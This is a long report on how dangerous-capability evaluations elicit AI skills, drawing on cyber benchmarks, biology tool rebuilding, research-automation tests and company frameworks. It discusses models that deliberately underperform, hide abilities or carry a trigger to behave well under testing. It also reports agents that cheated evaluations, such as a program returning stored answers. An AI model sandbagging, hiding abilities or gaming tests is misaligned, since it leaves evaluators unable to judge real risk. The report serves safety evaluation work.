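Here "energy" is a score that is low for responses the training favours. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β is again the strength of the penalty. In RL, the energy of a response is minus its reward. For fine-tuning on demonstrations, Li and Liu work backwards to find the energy that would make the trained model match the demonstrations exactly:

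energy = −β ln(probability in the demonstrations / probability in the original model)

Suppose a response makes up half of the demonstrations. Its energy is −3.9β if the original model gives it one time in 100, and about −20β if the model gives it one time in a billion. The formula fails only when the original probability is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a language model, so the formula can't usefully distinguish bringing out a skill from creating one.

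Li and Liu therefore separate elicitation from creation by how readily the model can produce a behaviour in practice. They distinguish behaviour that the model already produces reliably, rare behaviour that appears if the model is sampled many times, behaviour that requires a chain of unlikely steps which ordinary sampling seldom completes, and behaviour that the model cannot produce without new information. Making the first two kinds more common is elicitation. Producing the other two takes search, rewards for partial progress, tools or new data, and is closer to creation.

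A tester could apply this to the model that improved after ten examples by giving the original version 1,000 attempts at each question. If it produced at least one right answer with sound working on most questions, the fine-tuning elicited the skill. If every attempt at a question failed, the success rate on it was probably below 0.3 per cent, and the skill was out of reach within 1,000 attempts. On multiple-choice questions, the tester would have to read the working, because guessing would produce many right answers.

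Whether a skill is within a password-locked model's reach depends on the computing budget. The model might fail 1,000 times without the password, then succeed after training on one demonstration. If the budget covers only repeated attempts, the demonstration counts as creating the skill, but if it also covers a little fine-tuning, the skill was already within reach. Li and Liu accept that reach depends on the model, sampling method, grading method and computing budget. They offer it as a way to diagnose what training did, and accept that there is no single correct way to measure it.

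### What planted skills leave untested

Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do each task well before hiding the skill. Recovering the skill shows that a method can reverse the hiding, but is little evidence of whether the same method could teach a skill the model never had. The hidden skill may also be unusually easy to find, because the strong answers came from training on exactly that task. And because the weak answers were attempts to imitate the strong ones, some were successful and RL could reinforce them. A model that is naturally bad at a task might not produce any successes.

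Skills may also be easier to recover when a late round of fine-tuning hid them. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the lock in place from the beginning. These networks needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks that learned the skill first and were locked later. That was still a small number of demonstrations, but the networks had only 18 million parameters. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that deliberately underperformed for reasons of its own.

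The design also works only for skills that researchers already know how to bring out, because they need strong answers to train the model and the password to measure the gap. Suppose a model could become expert at a job by practising for a month within one long task, but no shorter test or training run revealed this. Researchers would have no strong answers to build a locked version from. An elicitation method could therefore recover the whole gap in every password experiment and still miss that ability.

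## Dangerous-capability evaluations run with and without help

Evaluators can measure how much a particular kind of help adds even when they cannot tell whether a model has a hidden skill. In an evaluation with graded help, they give the model the same tasks several times, with a different amount of information each time. The difference in scores shows how much more someone with that information could get from the model, whether the help brought out an existing skill or supplied a new one.

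### Exploiting software flaws with and without a description

When researchers find a security flaw in a program, they usually publish a short description so that users know to install the fix. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit 15 known flaws in isolated copies of the affected software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts when given the descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without them. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions, so this help was useful only to a model that already had most of the necessary skills.

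Memory of published attacks is unlikely to explain GPT-4's success, because it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. However, the agent could search the web, so a description may also have helped it find more material about the flaw.

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is much harder for GPT-4 than exploiting it, but one of their results seems to complicate this. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of the five. If finding the flaw had been the only difficulty, it should have exploited most of them. Perhaps the descriptions also explained how the flaws worked. But GPT-4 may have identified each flaw in only one of its five attempts, leaving it a single chance to exploit each one. With a description, 40 per cent of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, one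 chance at each of the five flaws would produce at most one success about a third of the time, so the result could easily be luck.

### Benchmarks with set levels of help

Later benchmarks made the amount of help part of the design. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main version, the agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce a test that triggers it. The best agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the benchmark came out. GPT-4 had scored 87 per cent a year earlier, also with descriptions, but on different kinds of software and with five attempts at each flaw. Scores with help therefore depend on the task as well as on the help given.

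The CyberGym work also led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown flaws. An agent that scores low on the benchmark may still find new flaws, because each benchmark task requires finding one particular flaw, while any flaw counts in a free search.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests agents with three levels of help. On its website tasks, the agent receives only the site's address at the first level, also learns which pages have flaws at the second, and learns each flaw's type at the third. Its tasks on spreading through a network after an initial break-in also have three levels. This design gives more information than a comparison with and without a full description, because the level at which the score rises most shows whether the main obstacle was finding the flaws or diagnosing them. CVE-Bench and BountyBench, two benchmarks from 2025, also vary how much an agent learns about a flaw in advance.

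The strongest models now get top scores on some cybersecurity tests, which leaves no room to measure what help would add. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model also averaged 100 per cent on individual challenges in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On challenges about evading detection, it averaged only 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so tests like these could still show an improvement from help.

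### A hardened network compromised without help

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than an earlier one that a model first defeated in April, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

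Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in Constantin's headline are not typical.

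The models received an objective and no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier simulated networks. In this report's terms, the models acquired part of the procedure during the task through their own search.

The models had no advice, but several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-defended real network. Zorz lists those that AISI gives:

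- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, and the goal was narrow.
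- An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The setup error removed a stage of the attack, so it worked much like a hint that supplies the first part of a solution. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the attack. The Astra models completed the rest of the attack without help, but this does not show that they could have completed all of it.

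In its earlier evaluation, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings need not conflict, since Zero Energy was designed to be hardened but had these weaknesses at the time.

An unaided score also depends on how long the evaluator lets the model work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of that size would have turned about half its successes into failures. AISI reported earlier in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

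### Is the gap closing in cybersecurity?

Unaided performance has clearly risen since GPT-4 exploited one flaw in 15. It is harder to tell whether help now adds less, because none of these results include a current model's scores on the same attack tasks with and without information about the flaws. AISI thought a human steering the model could improve its results on Zero Energy, but did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

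The gap can also shrink because the tasks have become too easy. Suppose a model's unaided score on a set of tasks rises from 10 to 95 per cent, while its score with help rises from 85 to 99 per cent, so the gap falls from 75 points to 4. On harder tasks, the same model might score 5 per cent unaided and 60 per cent with help. Help would still make a large difference on those tasks, but an evaluator who kept using the old ones would miss it.

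The limited evidence from recent models suggests that help still matters on some tasks. On SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks, for example, GPT-6 Luna did better with human-written instructions, though the comparison covered only a few dozen attempts.

A current model has probably read descriptions of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues used, since these have been public for more than two years, so testing it on those flaws would not settle the question. A better test would use new flaws, or give graded hints to a model that fails unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy do not show whether it lacked one step or nearly all of them, but hints might have.

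### Knowledge removed from training and supplied in the prompt

Some developers try to make a model safer by removing dangerous knowledge from its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions chosen as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect was also hard to undo, even with fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

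But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the models could use it. Filtering had removed facts, but the models had still learned from the rest of the training data how to read a passage and reason from it. A test without documents would therefore measure only the model's recall and miss what it could do for a user who has the documents. For this kind of gap, a few paragraphs in a prompt can work better than a long training run.

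How well filtering survives fine-tuning seems to depend on the model. In October 2026, AISI reported on filtering in openly available protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. The filtering was effective and affected little else, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Training can also be a form of help. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous they could become once anyone could download and retrain them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI used RL to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it with web browsing on biology tasks related to creating threats, and on cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice system.

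The researchers wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already obtain, so they compared the retrained model with other models as well as with its original version. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not released for download and had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss seemed to add little or nothing beyond other downloadable models.

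A result like this depends on the training method, as the earlier RL results did. A developer with more money or higher-quality worked solutions might get further. Also, being weaker than o3 was reassuring in 2025, but that doesn't show how risky a downloadable model with the abilities of 2026 would be.

### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers describe a tool in a paper but withhold its code, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that withholding the code may not work as a safeguard if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper.

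*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking four agents to rebuild three tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and suitable training data, but no internet access. In one condition it also received the abstract of the paper describing the tool, and in the other the full paper. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original's. The table gives average scores over three attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences for a given shape.

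| Agent | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Average | 84.5% | 92.2% |

The full paper raised every agent's average score, but only Claude Opus 5 scored higher on every attempt with the paper than on any attempt without it. With three attempts each, the other agents' gains are less certain. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think that agents scored above 100 per cent because they worked harder on this one measure than the original developers had. Such scores do not mean that an agent built a better tool overall.

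The researchers also ran the original training code for 12 hours, and it reached 89 per cent of the published tool's performance. Claude Opus 5 did better with only the abstract, although the researchers had not adjusted the original code for such a short run. An agent needs the paper less if it can fill in the missing details itself.

Another possible explanation is that the paper was in the agents' training data. ProteinMPNN and its code have been public since 2022. A second model searched the records for signs that the agents recalled details they had not been given, and flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 7 of the 48 attempts on the other two tools. Agents that weren't given the paper may therefore still have used some of its contents. The full paper might make a larger difference for a tool that is new to the model.

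On the second tool, a molecular design program with unpublished code, all four agents matched the original when given only the abstract. They averaged 100.9 per cent of the original's performance with the abstract and 99.8 per cent with the paper. Because scores were already so high with the abstract, the test could not show whether the full paper helps. This result is stronger evidence about withheld code than the ProteinMPNN result, because the agents cannot have seen the code in training. However, the test measured only whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would be useful.

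No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent in both conditions, but its program returned known structures from a stored list instead of generating new ones. The program gave right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure, like the French-English dictionary in Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations, so it is important to check how models reached high scores there too.

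The failures on RFdiffusion3 are also hard to interpret. The original training code scored zero after 12 hours, so the time limit may have been too short for anyone to succeed.

For one agent, the choice of software made more difference than having the paper did. In a separate three-hour trial on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, Kimi K3 scored 71.9 per cent in the agent software used for the main experiment and zero in Claude Code, probably because it had trouble using the tools there. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so their results leave out a model that might have done better.

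### Models that help people in the laboratory

Some evaluations measure how much a model helps a person, because many biological tasks require someone to do the physical work. In a 2025 trial by Active Site, language models did not clearly improve novices' results in the laboratory. One common explanation for such findings is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by experience and can hardly learn from text.

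*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations between the participants and the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Missing tacit knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle, because even a novice with perfect technique would have failed by following a wrong instruction. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

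The trial tested two things at once, whether the models would give correct instructions and whether novices could follow them. A third group given instructions checked by an expert would have separated the two. Without one, the 2025 result is weak evidence about current models.

### Hints and missing code in AI research

Safety evaluators also watch for the ability to automate AI research, because it could speed up the development of more dangerous models. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, builds on a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the code behind one record and must match the improvement in the next. The agent may also receive a hint in one of three forms, from pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code) to a description written like a research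 paper.

The reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. Even when the agent knew the idea, it still had to write fast, correct code, which was too hard for it. This is nearly the opposite of GPT-4's result on the 15 software flaws, where a short description was almost enough.

*From Reproduction to Replication* varies the help by deleting one or more important functions from a research paper's code. The agent receives the paper and the remaining code, and has to restore the missing functions and run the experiment. Performance fell rapidly as more functions were deleted. Occasional mistakes compound here, as they do on other long tasks, so performance could fall this way even if the agent can write the harder functions.

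A harder test from December 2026 requires the agent to improve on published work. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the FrontierCS 2 benchmark, which removes the main contribution of a computer science paper from its code. The agent then has five hours to write something better, without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Reproducing the published code from memory would not be enough, because it would only match the researchers' result.

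The agents still had considerable help. The benchmark leaves in place all the code that the missing part depends on, so somebody has already chosen the problem and built a working system around it. The result shows that current agents can often find a good method for a well-defined problem, but not how often they would identify the problem themselves.

Training on the right tasks can also make up for a smaller model. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent to replicate research papers, with rewards from an automatic judge. The agent did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers outside its training set. It could use coding agents as tools, so some of the skill came from outside its own parameters. Even so, an evaluator who had tested only general-purpose models would have underestimated what a developer could achieve on these tasks.

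### Counting the help in bits

All these tests fix the help in advance and measure the score. An evaluator can instead measure how much help a model needs to finish a task. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, did this with the company's Gemini 1.0 models. For some tasks that the models could not complete alone, it estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply.

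For example, suppose an agent proposes eight possible actions and an expert picks the best one. The choice supplies at most three bits of information, because 2³ is 8. Ten such choices supply up to 30 bits. If only one of the eight actions is good each time, an agent choosing at random would get all ten right about once in a billion attempts. Two agents that both score zero unaided can therefore need very different amounts of help. One might need three bits, which it could replace by making about eight attempts, while another needs 30.

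However, even a few bits can be hard to obtain, as with the hidden positions in the parity problem. Choosing well among eight actions might take years of experience. The number of bits measures how much information the model lacks, but not how many people could provide it.

### Scores that cannot be compared

The table brings together the main scores from the three fields.

| Test | Less help | More help | What the help was | Date |
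|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: GPT-4 on 15 flaws, from Fang and colleagues | 7% | 87% | Description of the flaw | April 2024 |
| Cybersecurity: best agents on *CyberGym* | No score here | About 20% | Description of the flaw and source code | June 2025 |
| Cybersecurity: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, from AISI | 100% | Not measured | No advice, but a favourable setup error | December 2026 |
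| Biology: rebuilding ProteinMPNN, from Muthupandiyan and colleagues | 84.5% | 92.2% | Full paper instead of abstract | October 2026 |
| Biology: rebuilding the molecular design tool, from Muthupandiyan and colleagues | 100.9% | 99.8% | Full paper instead of abstract | October 2026 |
| AI research: Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCS 2, from Faisal | Not measured | 58% | All the code except the missing part | December 2026 |

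The percentages measure different things. Fang and colleagues count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. The biology figures compare the quality of two tools, so 84.5 per cent is not the agents' success rate.

The starting points differ even more. GPT-4 had no description of the flaw in its unaided runs, while the agents that rebuilt ProteinMPNN had an abstract, the training data and probably some memory of the paper. So the difference between the 80-point gap in the first row and the 8-point gap in the fourth isn't evidence that information matters less in biology than in cybersecurity.

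The rows also cannot show a trend over time, because the models, tasks and help all changed together. Only a comparison within a row isolates the effect of the help, and only three of the six rows contain one.

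## Whether evaluations without instruction misjudge danger, and what evaluators do about it

The differences between scores with and without help support a common worry about safety testing, which rests on three premises:

1. Models can carry out some harmful procedures that they would not find unaided.
2. After release, someone or something will supply those procedures.
3. Evaluations supply less help than that.

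If all three conditions hold for the same procedure, evaluation scores are too low. The argument fails if the model needs instructions that nobody outside the test has, or if the testers have already put the instructions in the prompt.

### Procedures that models do not find unaided

Agents fail many professional tasks that they pass when given human-written instructions, so models probably need instructions for some harmful tasks too. But a model that fails a harmful task may lack something other than instructions. In a long attack, it may know every step and still fail because it makes occasional mistakes. A guide would hardly help with this, but software that checked each step might.

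Other tasks require physical work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower level, High, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It can reach the higher level, Critical, by using laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model without such equipment depends on a person to do the laboratory work, and better instructions in the model's prompt will not make that person more skilful.

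Models also find many procedures that nobody could have given them in a prompt. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been unproved since 1991, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

A second example comes from cryptography. Some widely used US standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in October 2026, describes how an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase,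 so the best advice available would have misled the model.

People chose both problems, and in both a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, by verifying each line of a formal proof or by running the generator and comparing the result with the published seeds. A model can make thousands of attempts when each check takes a second, but not when each takes a week in a laboratory. Discoveries like these are therefore weaker evidence about biology than about software.

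In cybersecurity, models now find much of what they once had to be told. GPT-4 exploited only one of 15 known flaws when it was not given their descriptions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders directing Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

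So the first premise is true of fewer procedures than it was two years ago. A test without instructions can reveal the danger when a model can find the procedure itself, but only if the model has enough time and compute.

### Public guides and secret recipes

McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. This is evidence that people try to misuse released models, but it does not show that they had instructions the models lacked.

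The second premise is easy to accept when the instructions are public. Anyone who finds a guide online can paste it into a prompt, and an agent with web access may find it without being told to look. A tester should therefore assume that a released model will have access to any relevant guide that is easy to find.

Secret instructions are harder to deal with. Suppose only a few specialists know the recipe for some harmful task. The table gives invented chances of success for attackers who are otherwise alike.

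| | Without the recipe | With the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1% | 5% |
| With the model | 10% | 60% |

Most of the danger comes from combining the model with the recipe, since neither helps an attacker much alone. But the developer controls only the release of the model, so the release decision depends on how much the model adds to each attacker's chance of success, which is 55 percentage points for those who have the recipe and 9 for those who don't. If the only people with the recipe are twenty specialists who have no wish to use it, the 55-point increase adds little risk until the recipe leaks. If the recipe alone gave a 55 per cent chance of success, the model would add only 5 points, and keeping the recipe secret would matter far more than withholding the model.

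Companies' thresholds include such comparisons. OpenAI's High level for biology counts help only if it goes beyond what a novice could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

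A test for this threshold should not put the specialist's secret recipe in the prompt, because its purpose is to find out whether the model can replace the specialist. With the recipe included, the test would measure how much the model helps someone who already has a specialist's knowledge. That help may also be dangerous, but it is a different risk and involves far fewer people.

### How much help evaluations already give

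The third premise is false for many evaluations. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before releasing it, and several cybersecurity benchmarks give hints at set levels. Under its framework, OpenAI also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best software available for running it as an agent. Most users can do less with the released model, because it refuses many harmful requests.

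Outside evaluators are often worse off, with only black-box access and a few days to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds everything else, including fine-tuning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for safety, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access and time can reduce errors in both directions, because evaluators can search more thoroughly for missed abilities and repeat tests that gave suspiciously high scores.

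Evaluators with black-box access can still put a guide in the prompt, so leaving one out is a choice about the test. Written instructions are one of the few strong forms of help they can give a model.

Developers' own tests can also give models too little help. In an October 2024 entry in its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking for a chain of thought or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Such omissions can still matter a great deal, because an attacker who makes many attempts and can recognise a success needs only one of them to work.

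### Lower bounds and inflated scores

Even if all three premises hold, whether a score is "too low" depends on what people use the score for. A score of 30 per cent may accurately measure what the model does without instructions. It is too low only as an estimate of what users could get from the model.

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because methods keep improving. If a score of 30 per cent means "at least 30 per cent", a later score of 48 per cent with a guide does not contradict it. But a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe, so a decision to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound. Redwood Research defines the purpose of a capability evaluation as finding that upper bound.

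If a model scores below preset levels on automated tests, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI commits to taking uncertainty into account but doesn't specify how large an allowance to make for it.

Scores can also be too high. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could evade safety testing by behaving well until it sees the year 2024 in a prompt. Redwood Research points out that direct training on this task could probably teach even GPT-2 to do it. A high score would then be the result of that training, and little evidence of what the original model could do. Someone who could retrain a downloaded model might get the same result, but an ordinary user could not.

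Testers can reduce this problem by making the training tasks less like the test tasks. That creates the opposite risk, because a model that deliberately underperforms might do so only on tasks it was not trained on. Suppose testers train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five. If the model hides its ability on just one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may never correct this, so a low score on that task is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

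An inflated score is not a valid lower bound on a model's ability. If a model scored 48 per cent because its training examples closely resembled the test questions, it might score only 20 per cent on new tasks.

### What "systematically" would require

A few examples where help raised a model's score show that unaided evaluations can understate danger. The claim that they *systematically* understate it is stronger, because it means most errors go in that direction across many models, tasks and kinds of evaluation.

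To test this claim, researchers would need a large set of evaluations chosen before the results were known. For each one, they would compare the score the developer relied on with the best performance that realistic users later obtained on equivalent tasks. SkillsBench, for example, could not serve as this set, because its reviewers rejected tasks on which instructions made no difference.

Suppose researchers compared 20 independent evaluations. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 15 or more would come out too low only about one time in 50, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of systematic error. Ten too low and ten too high would suggest that evaluations are imprecise, which calls for better measurement rather than a general upward correction.

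The size of the errors also matters. If instructions raise a score from 5 to 15 per cent and the threshold is 40 per cent, the unaided score was too low but the decision was right. A useful study would therefore also count how many decisions the later figure would have changed. The results with graded help do not provide that count, since most of them compare conditions within one benchmark and do not track a released model in use.

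### What people could get and what the model might do

In his post for Redwood Research, Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that human adversaries could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous thing the model itself might do if something in deployment brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

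For human adversaries, the developer employs a red team, people who play the attackers. The estimate is sound if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The team is probably larger and more skilled than the terrorists combined. It is weaker than the whole community of people who publish new methods, but it can read what they publish, just as the terrorists can.

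This comparison also applies to instructions. The red team should have every guide the attackers could find, and the skill to recognise a good one. A team with excellent programmers and no biologists might be better at using the model than any attacker but still fail to give it a procedure that a biology graduate would know.

A different problem with generalization-bounding elicitation is that the model might be better than its testers at finding a good approach. Clymer notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training a model to copy the humans might therefore make it worse. A human-written guide could have the same effect, so even a score with expert instructions might not be the model's best.

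Clymer's hardest case is an ability that the model learns in context, while it works and without changes to its parameters. Suppose a model keeps an internal state that it updates as it reads and acts. Training on tasks that last days might teach it a general way of learning that also works over a month. Developers might be unable to train month-long learning directly, because training such networks on very long sequences often fails to converge. A model that chose to hide this ability could then succeed, since no training run would reward it for showing the ability, and tests with planted skills wouldn't detect it either.

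Testers could also misjudge a model that hides nothing. If their longest test lasts a day, they would not see what the model learns in its fourth week. The second premise would then become true without human help, because the model would learn the procedure from its own experience.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misaligned models separately from human misuse. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists several limitations, including that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

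### What companies and governments require

When testing its models, Google DeepMind aims to put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. That standard includes using public guides, since such a person would look for them, but by itself it doesn't account for guides published after the test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing among several answers and having copies of a model criticise each other, but does not include fine-tuning. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute by five to twenty times. It also models attackers who differ in technical ability, knowledge of the field and computing resources. An attacker who knows more about the field can give the model better instructions and recognise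 wrong answers. The institute suggests that these experiments may also help forecast what later models will do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires tests to approximate everything that the relevant adversary could extract from the model, with fine-tuning if the company plans to release the parameters. OpenAI also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". A new guide could prompt a reassessment, but the framework's examples of changes that require fresh testing are new models, new features and releases of parameters. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation and explains how OpenAI's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code of Practice. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical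 capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect the abilities of future models.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and dangerous ones, and for using 1 per cent of computing on elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let Anthropic release a model under its standard safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

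The current version, from July 2026, sets no standard for elicitation in its main text. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. The report must describe the evaluations and other evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. A single low score is now less likely to settle a decision automatically. But outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether the tests gave the model enough help, so their judgment depends largely on how fully each report describes the tests.

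New public instructions can make an old model more dangerous without any change to the model, but they do not trigger an early report under Anthropic's policy. The policy requires an analysis between regular reports only when the company deploys or identifies a significantly more capable or risky model. Anthropic can take the instructions into account in its next regular report.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that companies must use risk levels with built-in safety margins, and that their risk analysis includes monitoring after release. The Code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues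 point out that it doesn't define the word in practical terms.

| Organisation or rule | Instructions available at the time of the test | Instructions that appear after release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Covered if a motivated bad actor would use them | Not covered by this standard alone |
| AI Security Institute | Covered through the attacker's assumed knowledge | Forecasting only |
| OpenAI | Covered if the relevant adversary would have them | Covered in general terms by reassessment "as needed" |
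| Anthropic | No current standard | May enter the next regular Risk Report |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered if potential misusers would have them | Covered in general terms by monitoring |

All these approaches allow for public instructions that already exist. Their provisions for instructions published later are much less specific and depend on someone noticing a new guide and deciding that it matters.

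### A decision near the threshold

Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards if a model completes at least 40 per cent of a set of attack tasks. The model completes 30 per cent unaided and 48 per cent when given a guide that anyone can find online. If the threshold concerns what users could achieve, the developer should use the 48 per cent figure and add the safeguards, because any user can supply the guide.

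The answer could be different if the threshold concerns what the model does without help. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical cybersecurity ability is that a model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The unaided score of 30 per cent is the right measurement for a criterion like this, and giving the model the guide would invalidate the test.

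The developer also has to know how the 40 per cent threshold was chosen. Experts may have set it for unaided scores, reasoning that a model that completes 40 per cent of the tasks alone would complete about 60 per cent with informed users. The threshold would then already allow for help, and comparing it with the aided score of 48 per cent would count that help twice. The developer should instead compare 48 per cent with 60 per cent, and the model would pass. Experts who set a threshold therefore need to state the level of help it applies to.

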